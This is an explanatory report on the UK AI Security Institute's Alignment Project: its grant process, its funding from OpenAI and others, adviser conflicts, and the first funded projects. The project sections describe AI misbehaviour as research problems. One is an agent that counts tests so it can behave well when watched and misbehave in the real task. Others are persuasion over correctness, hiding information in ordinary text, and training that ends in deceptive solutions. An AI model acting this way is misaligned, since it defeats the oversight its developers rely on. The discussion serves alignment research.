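The mathematician had 500 words to explain the problem and her solution, 500 for the planned results and timetable, and 200 for the budget. She could not submit anything over these limits. She also listed up to five relevant publications or other outputs and chose the research area that fitted best. She needed only a rough budget and could apply before her university had formally approved the project.

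After checking that she was eligible, AISI passed the form to its Research Sponsors, who judged it on five criteria. The UK AI Security Institute described them in its application guidance:

| Criterion | What an applicant had to show |
|---|---|
| Relevance | A well-defined problem that matters to the fund's aims |
| Feasibility | Clear goals and methods that are realistic for the time and money |
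| Innovation | A new approach, not just a small improvement to existing work |
| Actionability | Tangible results and a plan for getting others to use them |
| Capacity | A team with the right expertise and a reasonable budget |

A proposal had to pass all five criteria, so a brilliant idea could not make up for an unrealistic plan. A proposal with a two-in-three chance on each criterion would pass all five only 13% of the time if the results were independent. In practice the criteria overlap, since a vague proposal is likely to do badly on several. AISI also told applicants that it judged the forms "holistically", which is hard to reconcile with a strict pass-or-fail test. Reviewers may have used the criteria as a minimum and then chosen the best of the proposals that passed.

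Actionability is probably the hardest criterion for a theorist to meet, because AISI asked applicants to consider what industry or regulators need, and few companies or regulators need a theorem about debate. But AISI also said it had no preference between theory and experiments, or between immediate and long-term benefits. A theorist's best answer would be to name the claim in a safety case that her theorem would support, as AISI's alignment team did when choosing its own research questions.

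AISI planned to announce the shortlist on 17 September, a week after the deadline. It received more than 800 forms, each with up to 1,200 words in the three main answers, so the total could have been nearly a million words. Reviewers would have had to assess about 160 forms per working day if they started after the deadline, though they could have read early applications sooner. AISI did not say in its February announcement whether it had met the 17 September date.

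### What a Research Sponsor did

AISI shortlisted 101 proposals and assigned each a Research Sponsor according to its subject. The applicant and Sponsor then had until 15 October to develop the proposal and write a detailed budget. Sponsors could help narrow the question, criticise the method, identify risks and check the final draft. AISI says Sponsors also worked on each project's "theory of change", an explanation of how the research would have its intended effect.

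This help is most valuable to people from other fields, whom the fund was trying to recruit. The mathematician might propose a theorem that assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. A Sponsor could point out that AISI already has such results, and that a weaker theorem about debaters with realistic computing power would be more useful. Without this advice, a reviewer might reject a good mathematician's application because it addressed the wrong problem.

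However, Sponsors may steer applicants towards AISI's own ideas, and some of the variety that outside researchers bring could be lost if the same small group advised them all. Sponsoring also takes a lot of time. One working day on each of 101 proposals would occupy about five people full-time for four weeks. It is difficult to tell how much Sponsors improved the proposals, because every shortlisted applicant had one and there is no comparison group.

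Sponsors had no vote on the full applications. AISI kept them off the final panel "to avoid advocacy bias", since someone who has spent weeks improving a proposal will want it to win. The rule also makes it easier for an applicant to reject bad advice, because the adviser does not decide who gets funded. A separate panel assessed the applications and gave its recommendations to a selection board, which made the final decisions. AISI did not let Sponsors tell applicants the result.

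This separation applied only to the second stage. Sponsors had already reviewed the expressions of interest, and about 94% of all unsuccessful proposals failed at that point. AISI's own researchers therefore had a large influence on which ideas the independent panel saw. The Sponsors had not yet worked with the applicants, so they had less reason to favour anyone, but they could still have been biased towards approaches they already liked. AISI promised to consider conflicts of interest from this first review onwards, but did not explain how in its guidance.

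### Success rates

The 800 or more applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted about 13% of them and funded 59% of the shortlist, so at most 7.5% of all applications succeeded. The overall rate was similar in AISI's earlier Systemic AI Safety Grants, but the first cut there was less severe:

| | Systemic AI Safety Grants | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | Over 300 | Over 800 |
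| Shortlisted | 82 (at most 27%) | 101 (at most 13%) |
| Funded | 20 (24% of the shortlist) | 60 (59% of the shortlist) |
| Overall success rate | At most 6.7% | At most 7.5% |

A small shortlist saves work for applicants. Only 41 teams wrote a full application to the Alignment Project and received no funding, compared with 62 shortlisted teams in the earlier scheme, even though the Alignment Project had more than twice as many applications. But it also meant that most of the selection depended on a 1,200-word form. AISI gave no individual feedback to unsuccessful applicants, so about 700 teams did not learn which criterion they had failed. They could apply again in a later round if they revised their proposals.

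The 59% rate partly reflects money the fund did not have when it opened, such as the grant from OpenAI. The original £15 million would have paid for only 33 projects at an average of £450,000 each, about a third of the shortlist.

The UK government says the successful projects came from eight countries, so at least 34 of the 42 countries with applicants had no winning project. Many of those countries may have sent only one or two applications, which is why this is not evidence of bias.

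### When applicants heard

AISI planned to notify applicants between 5 and 19 November 2025. The government announced the 60 projects on 19 February 2026, three months after that period ended.

Applicants probably did not have to wait that long. The ELLIS Institute (2026), an AI research institute in Tübingen, Germany, announced its grant on 10 February. The AI Security Institute also wrote on the fund's website that it had awarded grants "in 2025", although the government wrote in its press release that they were awarded on the day of the announcement.

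The most likely explanation is that AISI approved some grants before the end of 2025 and that the government held the news until the AI Impact Summit in India, where ministers also announced the new backers. AISI may have approved other grants later, once it knew how much extra money it had. None of these announcements gives the date applicants received their results.

### What a grant pays for

AISI covers all of a project's eligible costs, including salaries, contractors, software, small equipment and travel. Suppose the mathematician's one-year project needs £200,000 for salaries, £30,000 for cloud computing and £10,000 for travel. Her university can add 20% of the salary costs, or £40,000, for overheads such as office rent and administration, bringing the total to £280,000. The university can instead calculate its own overheads, but approval then takes longer because AISI has to review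 the figure.

The grant does not cover training or a reserve for unexpected costs. If the project runs over budget, the mathematician can ask for more money, but AISI does not guarantee it. Foreign institutions also bear a currency risk, because they must set the budget in pounds at the exchange rate on the day they apply. If the pound then fell by 5% against the euro, a German university with the same £280,000 grant would lose the equivalent of £14,000.

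AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after the recipient has reported on its milestones. The project would cost about £23,000 a month. If AISI paid each month's costs one month later, the university would have spent about £47,000 before it received anything. A large university can afford this, but a three-person non-profit might have to borrow. AISI allowed one payment in advance in exceptional circumstances. An organisation with small savings could also struggle to pass the financial check. These rules may have put off some of the small teams AISI wanted to attract.

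Payment in arrears protects public money, because AISI can stop paying if the work stops and seldom has to recover anything. It suits experimental work, such as testing three models by June, better than mathematics, because a mathematician cannot promise to prove a conjecture by a set date or even be sure that it is true. AISI accepts research papers as deliverables, so a paper disproving the conjecture could presumably count.

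### Other conditions

The university has two weeks to sign the funding agreement and usually cannot negotiate the terms. If the mathematician moves to another university during the project, the agreement ends. If she cannot finish the work, the funders may stop paying or ask for part of the money back, unless she has a good reason. The Research Sponsor continues to advise the project after the award, and AISI typically expects a monthly call with them. AISI also checks a final report against the agreed results.

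Recipients own any intellectual property they develop, but they give the fund a free, worldwide licence to use it and to let others use it. This hardly matters to a mathematician, since anyone can use a published theorem. It would matter more to a company that developed a program for monitoring AI agents, because the fund could let a competitor use the program for free.

AISI decides limits on publication case by case, and told applicants to check the requirements with their funder before releasing results. There are good reasons to restrict some findings, such as a new way to make a model evade its safeguards. But academics need publications for their careers, and applicants could not know in advance what they would be allowed to publish. The ELLIS Institute, at least, plans to release its tests, methods and code openly.

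### Project length and hiring

AISI gave applicants conflicting advice about how long a project should last. On launch day, it recommended 4 to 6 months, with longer projects considered case by case. Two weeks later, it limited this advice to projects it funded directly and recommended 6 to 24 months for the fund as a whole. However, AISI still based its cost guidance on every project lasting 4 to 6 months. To use the maximum grant of £1 million in six months, a project would have to spend about £167,000 a month, which is a lot unless it has a large team or uses a great deal of computing power.

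The shorter period may have been left over from the Challenge Fund. AISI seems to have adapted its question-and-answer document from that scheme, because the first version included a question about whether unsuccessful applicants could reuse their proposals "for the Challenge Fund". AISI corrected the name in the second version.

AISI's parent department, DSIT, is funding the ELLIS Institute's project for two years, with five researchers working on it full-time, so it did not treat six months as a limit. The institute might not have proposed a project this large if it had taken the original advice literally.

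Short projects are especially hard for universities that have to hire. At first, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) expected projects to start within two weeks of signing the agreement. One applicant objected that this left no time to recruit. AISI replied that applicants could include hiring time in their plans, and that it would try to accommodate starts as late as March 2026. It also changed the timetable to "ideally within 2 weeks" but left the stricter wording elsewhere in the same document.

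If the mathematician needs three months to find a postdoctoral researcher, she loses half of a six-month project but only an eighth of a two-year one. Quick starts therefore favour established groups that already have suitable staff over newcomers to alignment. Studies with human participants may also need ethical approval, and AISI decided case by case whether funding could begin before approval was granted.

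Doctoral students are also difficult to fund this way. The grant can pay for a student's work on the project, but AISI does not intend it to cover a full four-year doctorate. Even with a two-year grant, the university would have to find money for the other two years.

### The route for companies

AISI told companies that they might receive venture capital from the fund in exchange for equity, while universities and non-profits would normally receive grants. Some of the fund's backers were willing to consider applications from companies, subject to extra checks and conditions.

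AISI identified companies by asking applicants for their organisation's legal type. This did not clearly separate companies from universities, because AISI also told university applicants to describe their employer as a "limited or non-limited company". AISI promised that it would later explain when investors would make their offers.

British subsidy law further limited grants to businesses. AISI told applicants that an "enterprise" could be ineligible if it had received more than £315,000 in certain small public subsidies over the previous three financial years. Whether an organisation counts as an enterprise depends on what it does, not its legal form. A university doing basic research is not an enterprise, but a research body that sells AI models may be. AISI described the limit only in terms of past subsidies, but if a new grant also counts towards it, a company could not receive close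 to the fund's £1 million maximum under this rule. Private investment would presumably not count, which may be one reason for offering companies a separate route.

It is unclear whether any company received money this way. In February 2026 AISI called all 60 successful applicants "grant awardees" and mentioned no investments. In August its website still listed venture capital among the benefits for recipients, but named no company that had received any. Investors could have made deals with applicants that AISI did not announce, and a company could also have received an ordinary grant from a backer willing to fund businesses.

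## February 2026: OpenAI, Microsoft and the growth to £27 million

The fund's original £15 million would have paid for only about a third of the 101 shortlisted proposals. In February 2026 AISI announced another £12 million and six new backers, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, and Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, presented the news at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. The UK government published its press release on Thursday 19 February but worded it for the next day, when the summit ended, which is probably why press reports give different dates. OpenAI announced its grant on the 19th, and MLex's *OpenAI gives $7.5m to UK's global Alignment Project for AI safety* (2026) carried the company's statement that evening.

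### The new backers

The six joined the nine organisations that had backed AISI at the launch. The AI Security Institute gave an amount only for OpenAI.

| New backer | Kind of body | Known contribution | Published amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AI company | Grant | $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud computing company | "Support" of an unspecified kind | None |
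| Australia's AI Safety Institute | Australian government body | Not specified | None |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Philanthropic fund | Not specified | None |
| Sympatico Ventures | Venture capital firm | Not specified | None |
| Renaissance Philanthropy | Non-profit that manages funds for donors | Help with administering OpenAI's grant | None |

UKTN's *OpenAI and Microsoft pledge millions to fund UK’s AI Security Institute* gives no separate figure for Microsoft, and OpenAI's grant alone would justify the word "millions" in the headline. Microsoft sells cloud computing, so it may have given credits rather than cash, as AWS did at the launch. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic offered similar support to a new British biosecurity laboratory, worth up to £200 million, all of it in credits and access to models, according to Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab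 with OpenAI and Anthropic*.

Australia became the second foreign government to join, after Canada. Its AI Safety Institute, part of the industry department, tests AI models, advises regulators and takes part in international work on measuring what AI systems can do. Canada's contribution went only to researchers in Canada, but neither the British government nor AISI said in February whether Australia had set a similar condition.

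### Where the £27 million came from

The published figures allow only a partial breakdown of the total:

| Part of the fund | Amount | Share of £27 million |
|---|---|---|
| Original total, July 2025 | £15 million | 56% |
| – Canada's contribution | About £0.55 million | 2% |
| – Everything else | About £14.45 million | 54% |
| Added by February 2026 | £12 million | 44% |
| – OpenAI's grant | £5.6 million | 21% |
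| – Everything else | £6.4 million | 24% |

OpenAI therefore provided about 47% of the increase. It may not have been the largest new backer, because Microsoft could have given anything up to the remaining £6.4 million. Some of that remainder may have come from the founding backers, because AISI announced "new partners" and "£12m in additional funding" together without saying that the new partners had provided all of the money.

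Only the Canadian and OpenAI contributions, about £6.2 million or 23% of the total, are cash that can be traced to a particular backer. AWS's credits, worth up to £5 million, would raise the traceable share to about 41% if they counted towards the total, but they probably do not. The untraced part includes British taxpayers' contribution, so these figures do not show whether the fund is mainly public or private.

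At the average of £450,000 per project, the extra £12 million would pay for about 27 of the 60 projects, and OpenAI's grant would pay for about 12.

### "Available", "up to" and "awarded"

The British government and AISI have described the £27 million in three ways. In February both called it money "available" for alignment research. On 5 March Narayan (2026) called the fund a consortium "distributing up to £27m" in a written answer to a parliamentary question about loss of control over AI. By August AISI had written on the fund's website that it had awarded over £27 million in the first round.

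These descriptions could refer to different amounts, since "up to £27m" is a maximum and "over £27 million" is a minimum. If the money was available in February but not yet fully awarded, AISI could have kept some of it for the second round it was promising for the summer. If AISI had already awarded all of it to the first 60 projects, a second round would need new money.

The second reading is more likely. The government's February summary linked the whole £27 million to "some 60 projects", and OpenAI wrote that its grant would pay for more projects "in the current round". Narayan's "up to" is weak evidence against this, because it seems to be a standard phrase. An earlier ministerial answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, used almost the same words about the fund, with £15 million instead of £27 million.

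Researchers had not yet received most of the money, even if AISI had awarded all of it. AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, so a two-year project that started in March 2026 would receive its last payment in 2028. If projects stop early or spend less than planned, AISI would pay out less than it awarded.

### OpenAI's grant

OpenAI said it was funding outside researchers mainly because companies have no special advantage in theoretical work and because independent teams are insurance in case today's methods fail. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, added in the government's press release that no single organisation could solve the hardest problems "working in isolation". She said the grant complemented the company's own alignment research.

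OpenAI spends much of its internal effort on methods that it hopes will keep pace with more capable models. It also relies on releasing models gradually and learning from the problems that appear. If a mathematician published a proof that a certain kind of oversight cannot work, OpenAI could avoid investing in it. So the grant is partly in OpenAI's own interest, although its competitors could read the proof too.

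OpenAI wrote that Renaissance Philanthropy was "supporting the grant's administration" but gave no further detail. This could mean holding the money, checking recipients or paying them. It is also unclear whether Renaissance Philanthropy gave any money of its own, although AISI lists it as a partner in the same way as OpenAI and Microsoft.

An intermediary can put some distance between a company and the researchers it funds, but it normally follows the terms the donor has agreed to. None of the parties published those terms with the announcement.

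### Whether a backer can influence the grants

OpenAI said its funding does not "influence the existing process" for choosing projects. The timetable gives this some support, because AISI planned to decide on the full proposals in November 2025, three months before OpenAI announced the grant. But OpenAI may have promised the money well before the announcement, and AISI may have made some decisions later than planned.

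Before OpenAI joined, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote guidance that allowed each funder to review and score applications by its own criteria. This is compatible with OpenAI's statement if the company chose not to do so. The statement covers only OpenAI, and AISI did not say in February whether Microsoft, Anthropic or any other backer had scored proposals.

A company could also influence which projects are funded without scoring any applications. Suppose a selection board ranks 70 projects, the other backers can pay for the top 48, and a company offers to pay for 12 more. Funding numbers 49 to 60 would only extend the list, but if the company picked its 12 favourites from the remaining 22, it would be choosing a fifth of the funded projects itself. OpenAI wrote that it would "co-fund" the Alignment Project as a whole, which suggests that it did not pick individual projects, but it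 did not explicitly rule this out.

OpenAI's assurance covers only selection, but a backer could also affect what researchers publish, because AISI let publication limits vary with the source of funding. A team that found a serious flaw in one of OpenAI's models would want to know whether the company could delay its paper. There is no evidence that OpenAI asked for the right to do so, but it could easily remove the doubt by publicly promising not to delay papers.

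AISI has another reason to be careful, because it tests models from some of the companies that support the fund. OpenAI has little financial power over AISI, because the grants go to outside researchers rather than to AISI's testers, and OpenAI's £5.6 million is small compared with the institute's public funding. But if AISI hopes for another donation, it has some reason not to annoy the donor.

### Two advisers with other interests

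Two of the fund's seven advisers have links to organisations that have given or received money. Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in August 2024 (OpenAI, 2024). He chairs the company's four-person Safety and Security Committee, which can stop OpenAI from releasing a system the committee considers unsafe (Fortune, 2025). The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, still listed him as chair in September 2026.

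Kolter was advising the fund at its launch, and Transformer mentioned his seat on OpenAI's board at the time. OpenAI announced its grant seven months later, so the grant probably does not explain his appointment. His job at OpenAI is also to make the company more cautious, which is close to the fund's purpose. But he has a duty to an organisation that provided about a fifth of the money, and he could be reluctant to support research that would embarrass it.

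Yoshua Bengio's position raises a more serious concern because LawZero, a non-profit he founded, received a grant. LawZero is using the grant to develop Scientist AI, which is also the subject of a set of questions in AISI's research agenda. Reviewers judge proposals partly on how well they fit AISI's research priorities, so an adviser on those priorities could help his own project without seeing an application. Whether Bengio helped write the questions is not public.

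AISI put LawZero first among the three projects it described in February and openly named Bengio as its founder, but did not say that he advised the fund. On the same day, the government listed him as an adviser but gave only his academic posts. It also described Kolter as a professor at Carnegie Mellon without mentioning his connection to OpenAI. A reader would have to combine several documents to notice either conflict.

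The AI Security Institute had some safeguards. It describes the advisers' task as guiding the fund's research, and its published selection process includes no role for them. It also used a separate assessment panel and promised to consider conflicts of interest.

These safeguards are weaker than they sound, because AISI promised a panel independent of the Research Sponsors but not of the backers or the advisers. In its guidance and its February announcement, AISI did not name the members of the panel or the board, or say whether any backer had a seat or whether Bengio had stepped aside from any discussion of LawZero. Outsiders therefore cannot check how AISI handled this conflict of interest. LawZero may well have won its grant on merit, and a fund that excluded every adviser's organisation would lose some of the field's best researchers.

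AISI could be more open. When Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, he was also a technical adviser at the US government's centre for AI standards. The foundation announced that in his government role he would take no part in OpenAI matters or in any evaluation of models. A similar statement from AISI about Kolter and Bengio would resolve most of the questions about them.

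A later dispute involved two of the founding backers, Anthropic and the British research agency ARIA. Matt Clifford, ARIA's chair, took a lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain ARIA's chair. Chi Onwurah, the MP who chairs the Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to Narayan on 4 September 2026, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked what assessment the government had made and whether some conflicts were too serious for recusal to solve.

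She did not mention the Alignment Project, and Clifford's appointment came too late to affect the first 60 grants. But her questions would apply to any later round in which both organisations took part, because the rules let each of them score proposals.

### Criticism of the fund's size and its American backers

Quinn, in *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*, called £27 million a "rounding error" beside the trillions going into AI development, and questioned how seriously the companies and the British government were taking the project. He noted that OpenAI was close to a deal valuing it at $850 billion. Its $7.5 million grant was less than 0.001% of that valuation.

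AISI turned down 41 shortlisted proposals, which would have cost about £18 million at the average grant. The fund would have needed about two-thirds more money to support all of them. Some were probably not good enough, so £18 million is closer to an upper limit for the shortlist than to an estimate of the shortfall. The rejected proposals are still a better guide to how much more money alignment researchers could have used than a company's valuation is, because a company can't spend its valuation and the researchers couldn't use trillions of pounds anyway.

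The fund was nevertheless large for its field. OpenAI called it "one of the largest dedicated funding efforts for independent alignment research to date", and MLex dropped the "one of", calling it the largest of its kind. Quinn's complaint and OpenAI's description can both be true, because very little money goes to independent alignment research.

Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud computing company Civo, was more concerned about where the money came from. In Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026), he welcomed the investment but argued that safety also depends on where data is stored and who owns the infrastructure. He warned against making British AI "overly dependent on foreign-owned tech giants". Civo competes with Microsoft and AWS, so Boost has a commercial interest in this argument.

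His point about data is more relevant to public services than to a research fund, since where a proof about debate is stored doesn't affect its validity. Dependence is a greater problem for experimental projects, which may need AWS's computers and access to American companies' models. If a company withdrew its credits halfway through a project, the researchers might have to repeat their work on another system or abandon it.

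Neither Quinn nor Capacity reported a reply from AISI or the government to these criticisms. Capacity quoted Lammy calling the partnership "invaluable", but the quote came from the original announcement and did not address Boost's concern.

The government relied more heavily on American companies for the biosecurity laboratory it announced that October. The government put in £100 million, and credits and model access from OpenAI and Anthropic could make up two-thirds of the combined value. OpenAI's known share of the Alignment Project's funding was much smaller and came as a grant that could pay researchers' salaries.

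## The first 60 projects

The first 60 grants went to teams in eight countries, working in fields that include mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. The AI Security Institute published a list of awardees, but its announcement gave no totals by discipline, country or type of institution and described only three projects. Some recipients have described their own. These eleven give an idea of the range:

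| Project | Led from | Country | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | LawZero (non-profit) | Canada | Computer science |
| Mechanism and information design | Yale and MIT | US | Economics |
| Precision optimisation and symmetry breaking | Stanford | US | Physics |
| A Mathematical Model of Misalignment | Stanford | US | Reinforcement learning theory |
| (Mis)aligned Preferences | Stanford | US | Statistics |
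| Models' awareness of being tested | ELLIS Institute Tübingen | Germany | Machine learning |
| Safety guarantees for groups of AI agents | University of Toronto | Canada | Game theory |
| Simulated physics data as a benchmark | University of Toronto | Canada | Physics |
| Corrective training after release | University of Alberta | Canada | Statistics |
| Rare failures of language models | University of Alberta | Canada | Statistics |
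| Training on documents about good behaviour | Arcadia Impact (non-profit) | UK | Machine learning |

Eight of the eleven are at universities, two at non-profits and one at a research institute. They come from only four of the eight countries, and none is in cognitive science, so they are not a representative sample. Canada is prominent partly because CIFAR publicised all four projects it funded.

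The mean grant is about £450,000, but a typical grant may be much larger or smaller. For example, 30 grants of £100,000 and 30 of £800,000 would have the same mean. The four Canadian grants are worth only about £90,000 each for the first year, and the mean of the other 56 is about £476,000. The total and the number of projects are both approximate.

Projects also differ in length and in how much computing power they need. The ELLIS Institute's grant pays five people for two years, so £450,000 would provide £45,000 per person per year, including overheads. A team that trains large models may receive compute credits on top of its cash grant.

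By December 2026, at least two papers had acknowledged funding from AISI, one on how training shapes a model's motives and one on how to define a catastrophe. Other papers by the recipients describe work that began before the grants.

### Scientist AI

LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, is building a system meant to explain the world without pursuing goals. Bengio and his colleagues had proposed the idea by February 2025, five months before the fund opened. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites their paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*.

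The first part of the project is a "contextualization" system, which tracks where web text came from and how far to trust it. A language model learns by predicting text, and popular falsehoods help it do that as much as facts do. If the model instead learns that a particular kind of source made a claim, it can estimate how likely that source would be to make the claim if the claim were false.

For example, imagine that 10% of new sleeping pills work. A seller calls a pill effective 90% of the time if it works and 80% of the time if it does not. The seller's claim then raises the probability that the pill works only from 10% to 11%. If an independent trial gives a positive result for 80% of effective pills and 5% of useless ones, a positive result would raise the probability from 10% to 64%. A model that ignored the source would treat the seller's claim and the trial result alike. It might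 also count a thousand copies of the seller's text as a thousand pieces of evidence.

The AI Security Institute expects this system to make the model less likely to pick up bad behaviour from human writing. People lie, threaten and flatter online, and an ordinary model learns to continue such text. A model that treats a threat as a record of what somebody wrote should be less likely to imitate it. But somebody still has to judge how reliable each source is, which can vary by subject.

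The second part pairs a component that proposes hypotheses with one that checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero also trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, meaning that it should not pursue goals. A checker with no goals has no reason to deceive anyone or to approve a hypothesis because of the consequences.

This arrangement resembles debate, but an AI checker replaces the opponent and does much of the judge's work. If LawZero trains the component that proposes hypotheses with a reward that depends on the checker's approval, the component may learn to be persuasive instead of correct, just as unopposed debaters learned to announce that they had convinced the judge. Using ordinary language does not fully solve this, because a model can hide information in normal-looking text. Even if the system has no goals,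 if it can predict the effects of any action, a user or another program can ask it about many actions and carry out whichever best serves a harmful aim.

### Incentives and memory

Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are studying what rules and information would lead an AI system to behave well. Their 2026 paper on testing a model with unknown aims and abilities belongs to the same line of work. The project also covers "memory design" and how an AI system adapts to its user's preferences over time.

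Memory design relies on a developer's ability to decide what an AI agent remembers, which an employer cannot do with a worker. Changing what the agent remembers could change what it has reason to do.

Suppose an agent goes through 99 tests and then one real task, all of which look the same. Misbehaving in the real task would gain it 50 points, and misbehaving in a test would lose it 1 point. If it remembers the tests, it can count them, behave well in all 99 and then misbehave in the real task to gain 50 points. If it forgets everything between tasks, it cannot tell which one it is in. Misbehaving then has an expected value of 0.01 × 50 − 0.99 × 1, or −0.49, so it does better by behaving well every time.

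The example works only if the agent cannot recognise the real task from other clues. Forgetting also prevents an assistant from learning what its user likes. The first part of the project studies these trade-offs. An assistant that adapts closely to its user is more useful to her, but it may also learn which of its mistakes she fails to notice.

According to AISI, the economists aim to give developers and policymakers a systematic way to balance a system's abilities against its safety. They would have to say which memories are dangerous for an agent to keep, which is harder than deleting all of them. An agent may also be able to leave notes for itself in the files it works on, so clearing its memory might achieve little.

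### Energy Conserving Descent

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are trying to make the outcome of training more predictable. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures its errors. If θ stands for all the weights and F(θ) for the loss, ordinary gradient descent repeats one step:

θ(new) = θ − α∇F(θ)

The gradient ∇F(θ) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the step goes downhill, and α sets its length. Developers usually add momentum, which makes the weights move like a ball rolling through a landscape with friction:

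acceleration = −f × velocity − ∇F(θ)/m

Here f is the friction and m is the ball's mass. The ball gradually loses energy to friction and settles in a valley. A modern network's landscape has many valleys, and nobody can predict which one the ball will stop in.

Energy Conserving Descent (ECD), which Silverstein developed with G. Bruno De Luca, has no friction. Instead, the ball becomes heavier as the loss falls. Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*, describe its simplest version:

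m(θ) = (F(θ) − F₀)^(−η)

E = ½ × m(θ) × speed²

F₀ is a guess at the lowest possible loss, η controls how quickly the mass grows, and the energy E stays constant. A heavier ball with the same energy must move more slowly. If η is 2, the ball's speed is proportional to the gap between its current loss and F₀, so when the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.1, the speed falls to a tenth. The ball therefore keeps moving but spends most of its time where the loss is low.

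If the motion is chaotic enough, physics gives a formula for where the ball is likely to be after a long time:

p(θ) ∝ (F(θ) − F₀)^(−ηd/2)

In this formula, d is the number of dimensions in which the ball moves. The probability applies to each equal-sized patch of the landscape, so a valley's total probability depends on its size as well as its depth.

A developer could use such a formula to calculate the chance of a bad result and then lower it. Suppose a network can reach the same loss in two ways, one honest and one deceptive, and the deceptive region is nine times as large. Training would end in the deceptive region 90% of the time. Suppose the developer then adds a penalty that widens that region's loss gap by 10%. If ηd/2 is 50, the probability of each patch in the region falls by a factor of 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, and the chance of training ending there drops to about 7%. With ordinary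 gradient descent, the developer could add the same penalty but would have no comparable formula for its effect.

The AI Security Institute similarly describes the hope as steering training towards "more complex, aligned solutions rather than simpler, misaligned ones". The formula depends only on the loss, so it does not favour honesty by itself. The developer in the example still needs a penalty that can distinguish honest weights from deceptive ones, and no reliable test for this exists. Estimating the size of a region is also hard, because real networks have so many dimensions.

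ECD also trained transformers, the networks behind modern language models, badly. Silverstein and colleagues trace this to attention, the part of a transformer that determines which earlier words matter to the current one. Attention compares two lists of numbers, a query and a key, using the lengths of the arrows they represent and the angle between them. If both arrows turn together, the angle and the model's output stay the same, so the weights can rotate without changing the loss.

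Friction would gradually stop such rotation. Without friction, the rotation continues and uses up part of a fixed supply of energy that could have gone into reducing the loss. It also makes the motion less chaotic, which undermines the formula for p(θ). The remedy is to add random numbers to the queries and to another list, called the values, with new numbers drawn for each batch of training text. The added numbers give the arrows a preferred direction, so turning the arrows now changes the output.

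The researchers tested this on a small language model with 124 million weights, which they trained on 500 million tokens (words or parts of words). The table gives the loss on new text, where lower is better, for the best of two runs:

| Training method | Ordinary attention | Modified attention |
|---|---|---|
| ECD | 3.93 | 3.35 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 3.84 | 3.67 |
| AdamW | 3.38 | 3.53 |
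| SOAP | 3.49 | 3.33 |

AdamW and SOAP are more complicated than ECD and store about three numbers for each weight, compared with ECD's two. The change brought ECD almost level with SOAP and made AdamW worse. This fits the theory, because AdamW does not respect the rotational symmetry.

But the gain depended heavily on the network's activation function, a simple formula applied to each neuron's output. When the researchers replaced it with one more common in this type of model, ECD reached a loss of 3.17 with ordinary attention, and the new attention improved this by only 0.03. Scores on a set of logic puzzles rose by an average of 4.8 percentage points across 12 comparisons, but the increase was not statistically significant.

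This paper dates from 2 February 2026 and credits the Simons Foundation's programmes and the Miller Institute, so it is groundwork for the Alignment Project grant. The grant funds larger-scale tests, including whether the change to attention still helps and whether predictability gives developers any practical control. The second test matters far more for alignment, because a method that only trained models slightly faster would interest AI companies without making the models more honest.

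### What counts as a catastrophe

Ben Van Roy's project at Stanford, *A Mathematical Model of Misalignment*, is about how a training process can produce an AI system that poses a catastrophic risk. Van Roy (2025) introduces the problem in his lecture notes, *Reward Learning*, with the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and lost his food, water and daughter. Midas got exactly what he asked for, but his request poorly described what he wanted.

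A theory of such accidents needs a way to distinguish disasters from results that are merely disappointing. Researchers often compare an AI system with the best possible one, but a system that achieves half of the best result may still be very useful. Others compare it with the worst possible system, which would deliberately try to do harm, but an accident like Midas's involves no malice.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, suggest two other points of comparison. The baseline value is how well things would go if nobody used the AI system. The orthogonal value is how well they would go if the state of the world had nothing to do with what people want. A result V is catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1 unrelated to the η in ECD, if

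V ≤ η × (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) × (baseline value)

If the baseline is worth 100 and the orthogonal value is 0, a robot that breaks a vase might reduce the result to 99.99, which is a catastrophe of degree 0.0001. An AI system that destroyed half of everything people had built would cause a catastrophe of degree about 0.5.

Marklund and colleagues calculate both values for a simple world, a 48-by-48 grid. One randomly placed square is the best to be near and another is the worst. People have already moved close to the best square and keep moving towards it. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good starting position and 3.7 from expected progress. The orthogonal value is zero, because a position chosen regardless of people's wishes is as likely to be near the worst square as the best.

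With these numbers, an AI system that froze the world in its starting position without destroying anything would score 4.1, which makes it a catastrophe of degree 0.47. Losing future progress counts almost as heavily in this example as losing everything people have achieved so far. Some people would accept that, but it is not what most people mean by a catastrophe.

To define "nothing to do with what people want", Marklund and colleagues use the shortest computer program that describes how the world might develop and does not depend on people's preferences. Their example is the building game Minecraft, in a world of a billion cells that can each hold one of 440 kinds of block. Twelve symbols of Python code are enough to describe filling every cell at random. The researchers argue that no program this short could describe a fine city, because parks and buildings take longer to specify. For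 the same reason, it could not describe a city the player would hate, such as one where every building looks like a giant spider. The orthogonal value is therefore far below the baseline but well above the worst case.

They present this part as an informal argument, not a proof. It depends on the programming language, since the ideal city could be the shortest program in a language invented for that purpose, though they regard such languages as pathological. The definition is also limited by its use of averages. A system with a 1% chance of ruining everything and a 99% chance of changing nothing scores the same as one certain to cause a 1% loss, though a regulator would probably treat the two very differently.

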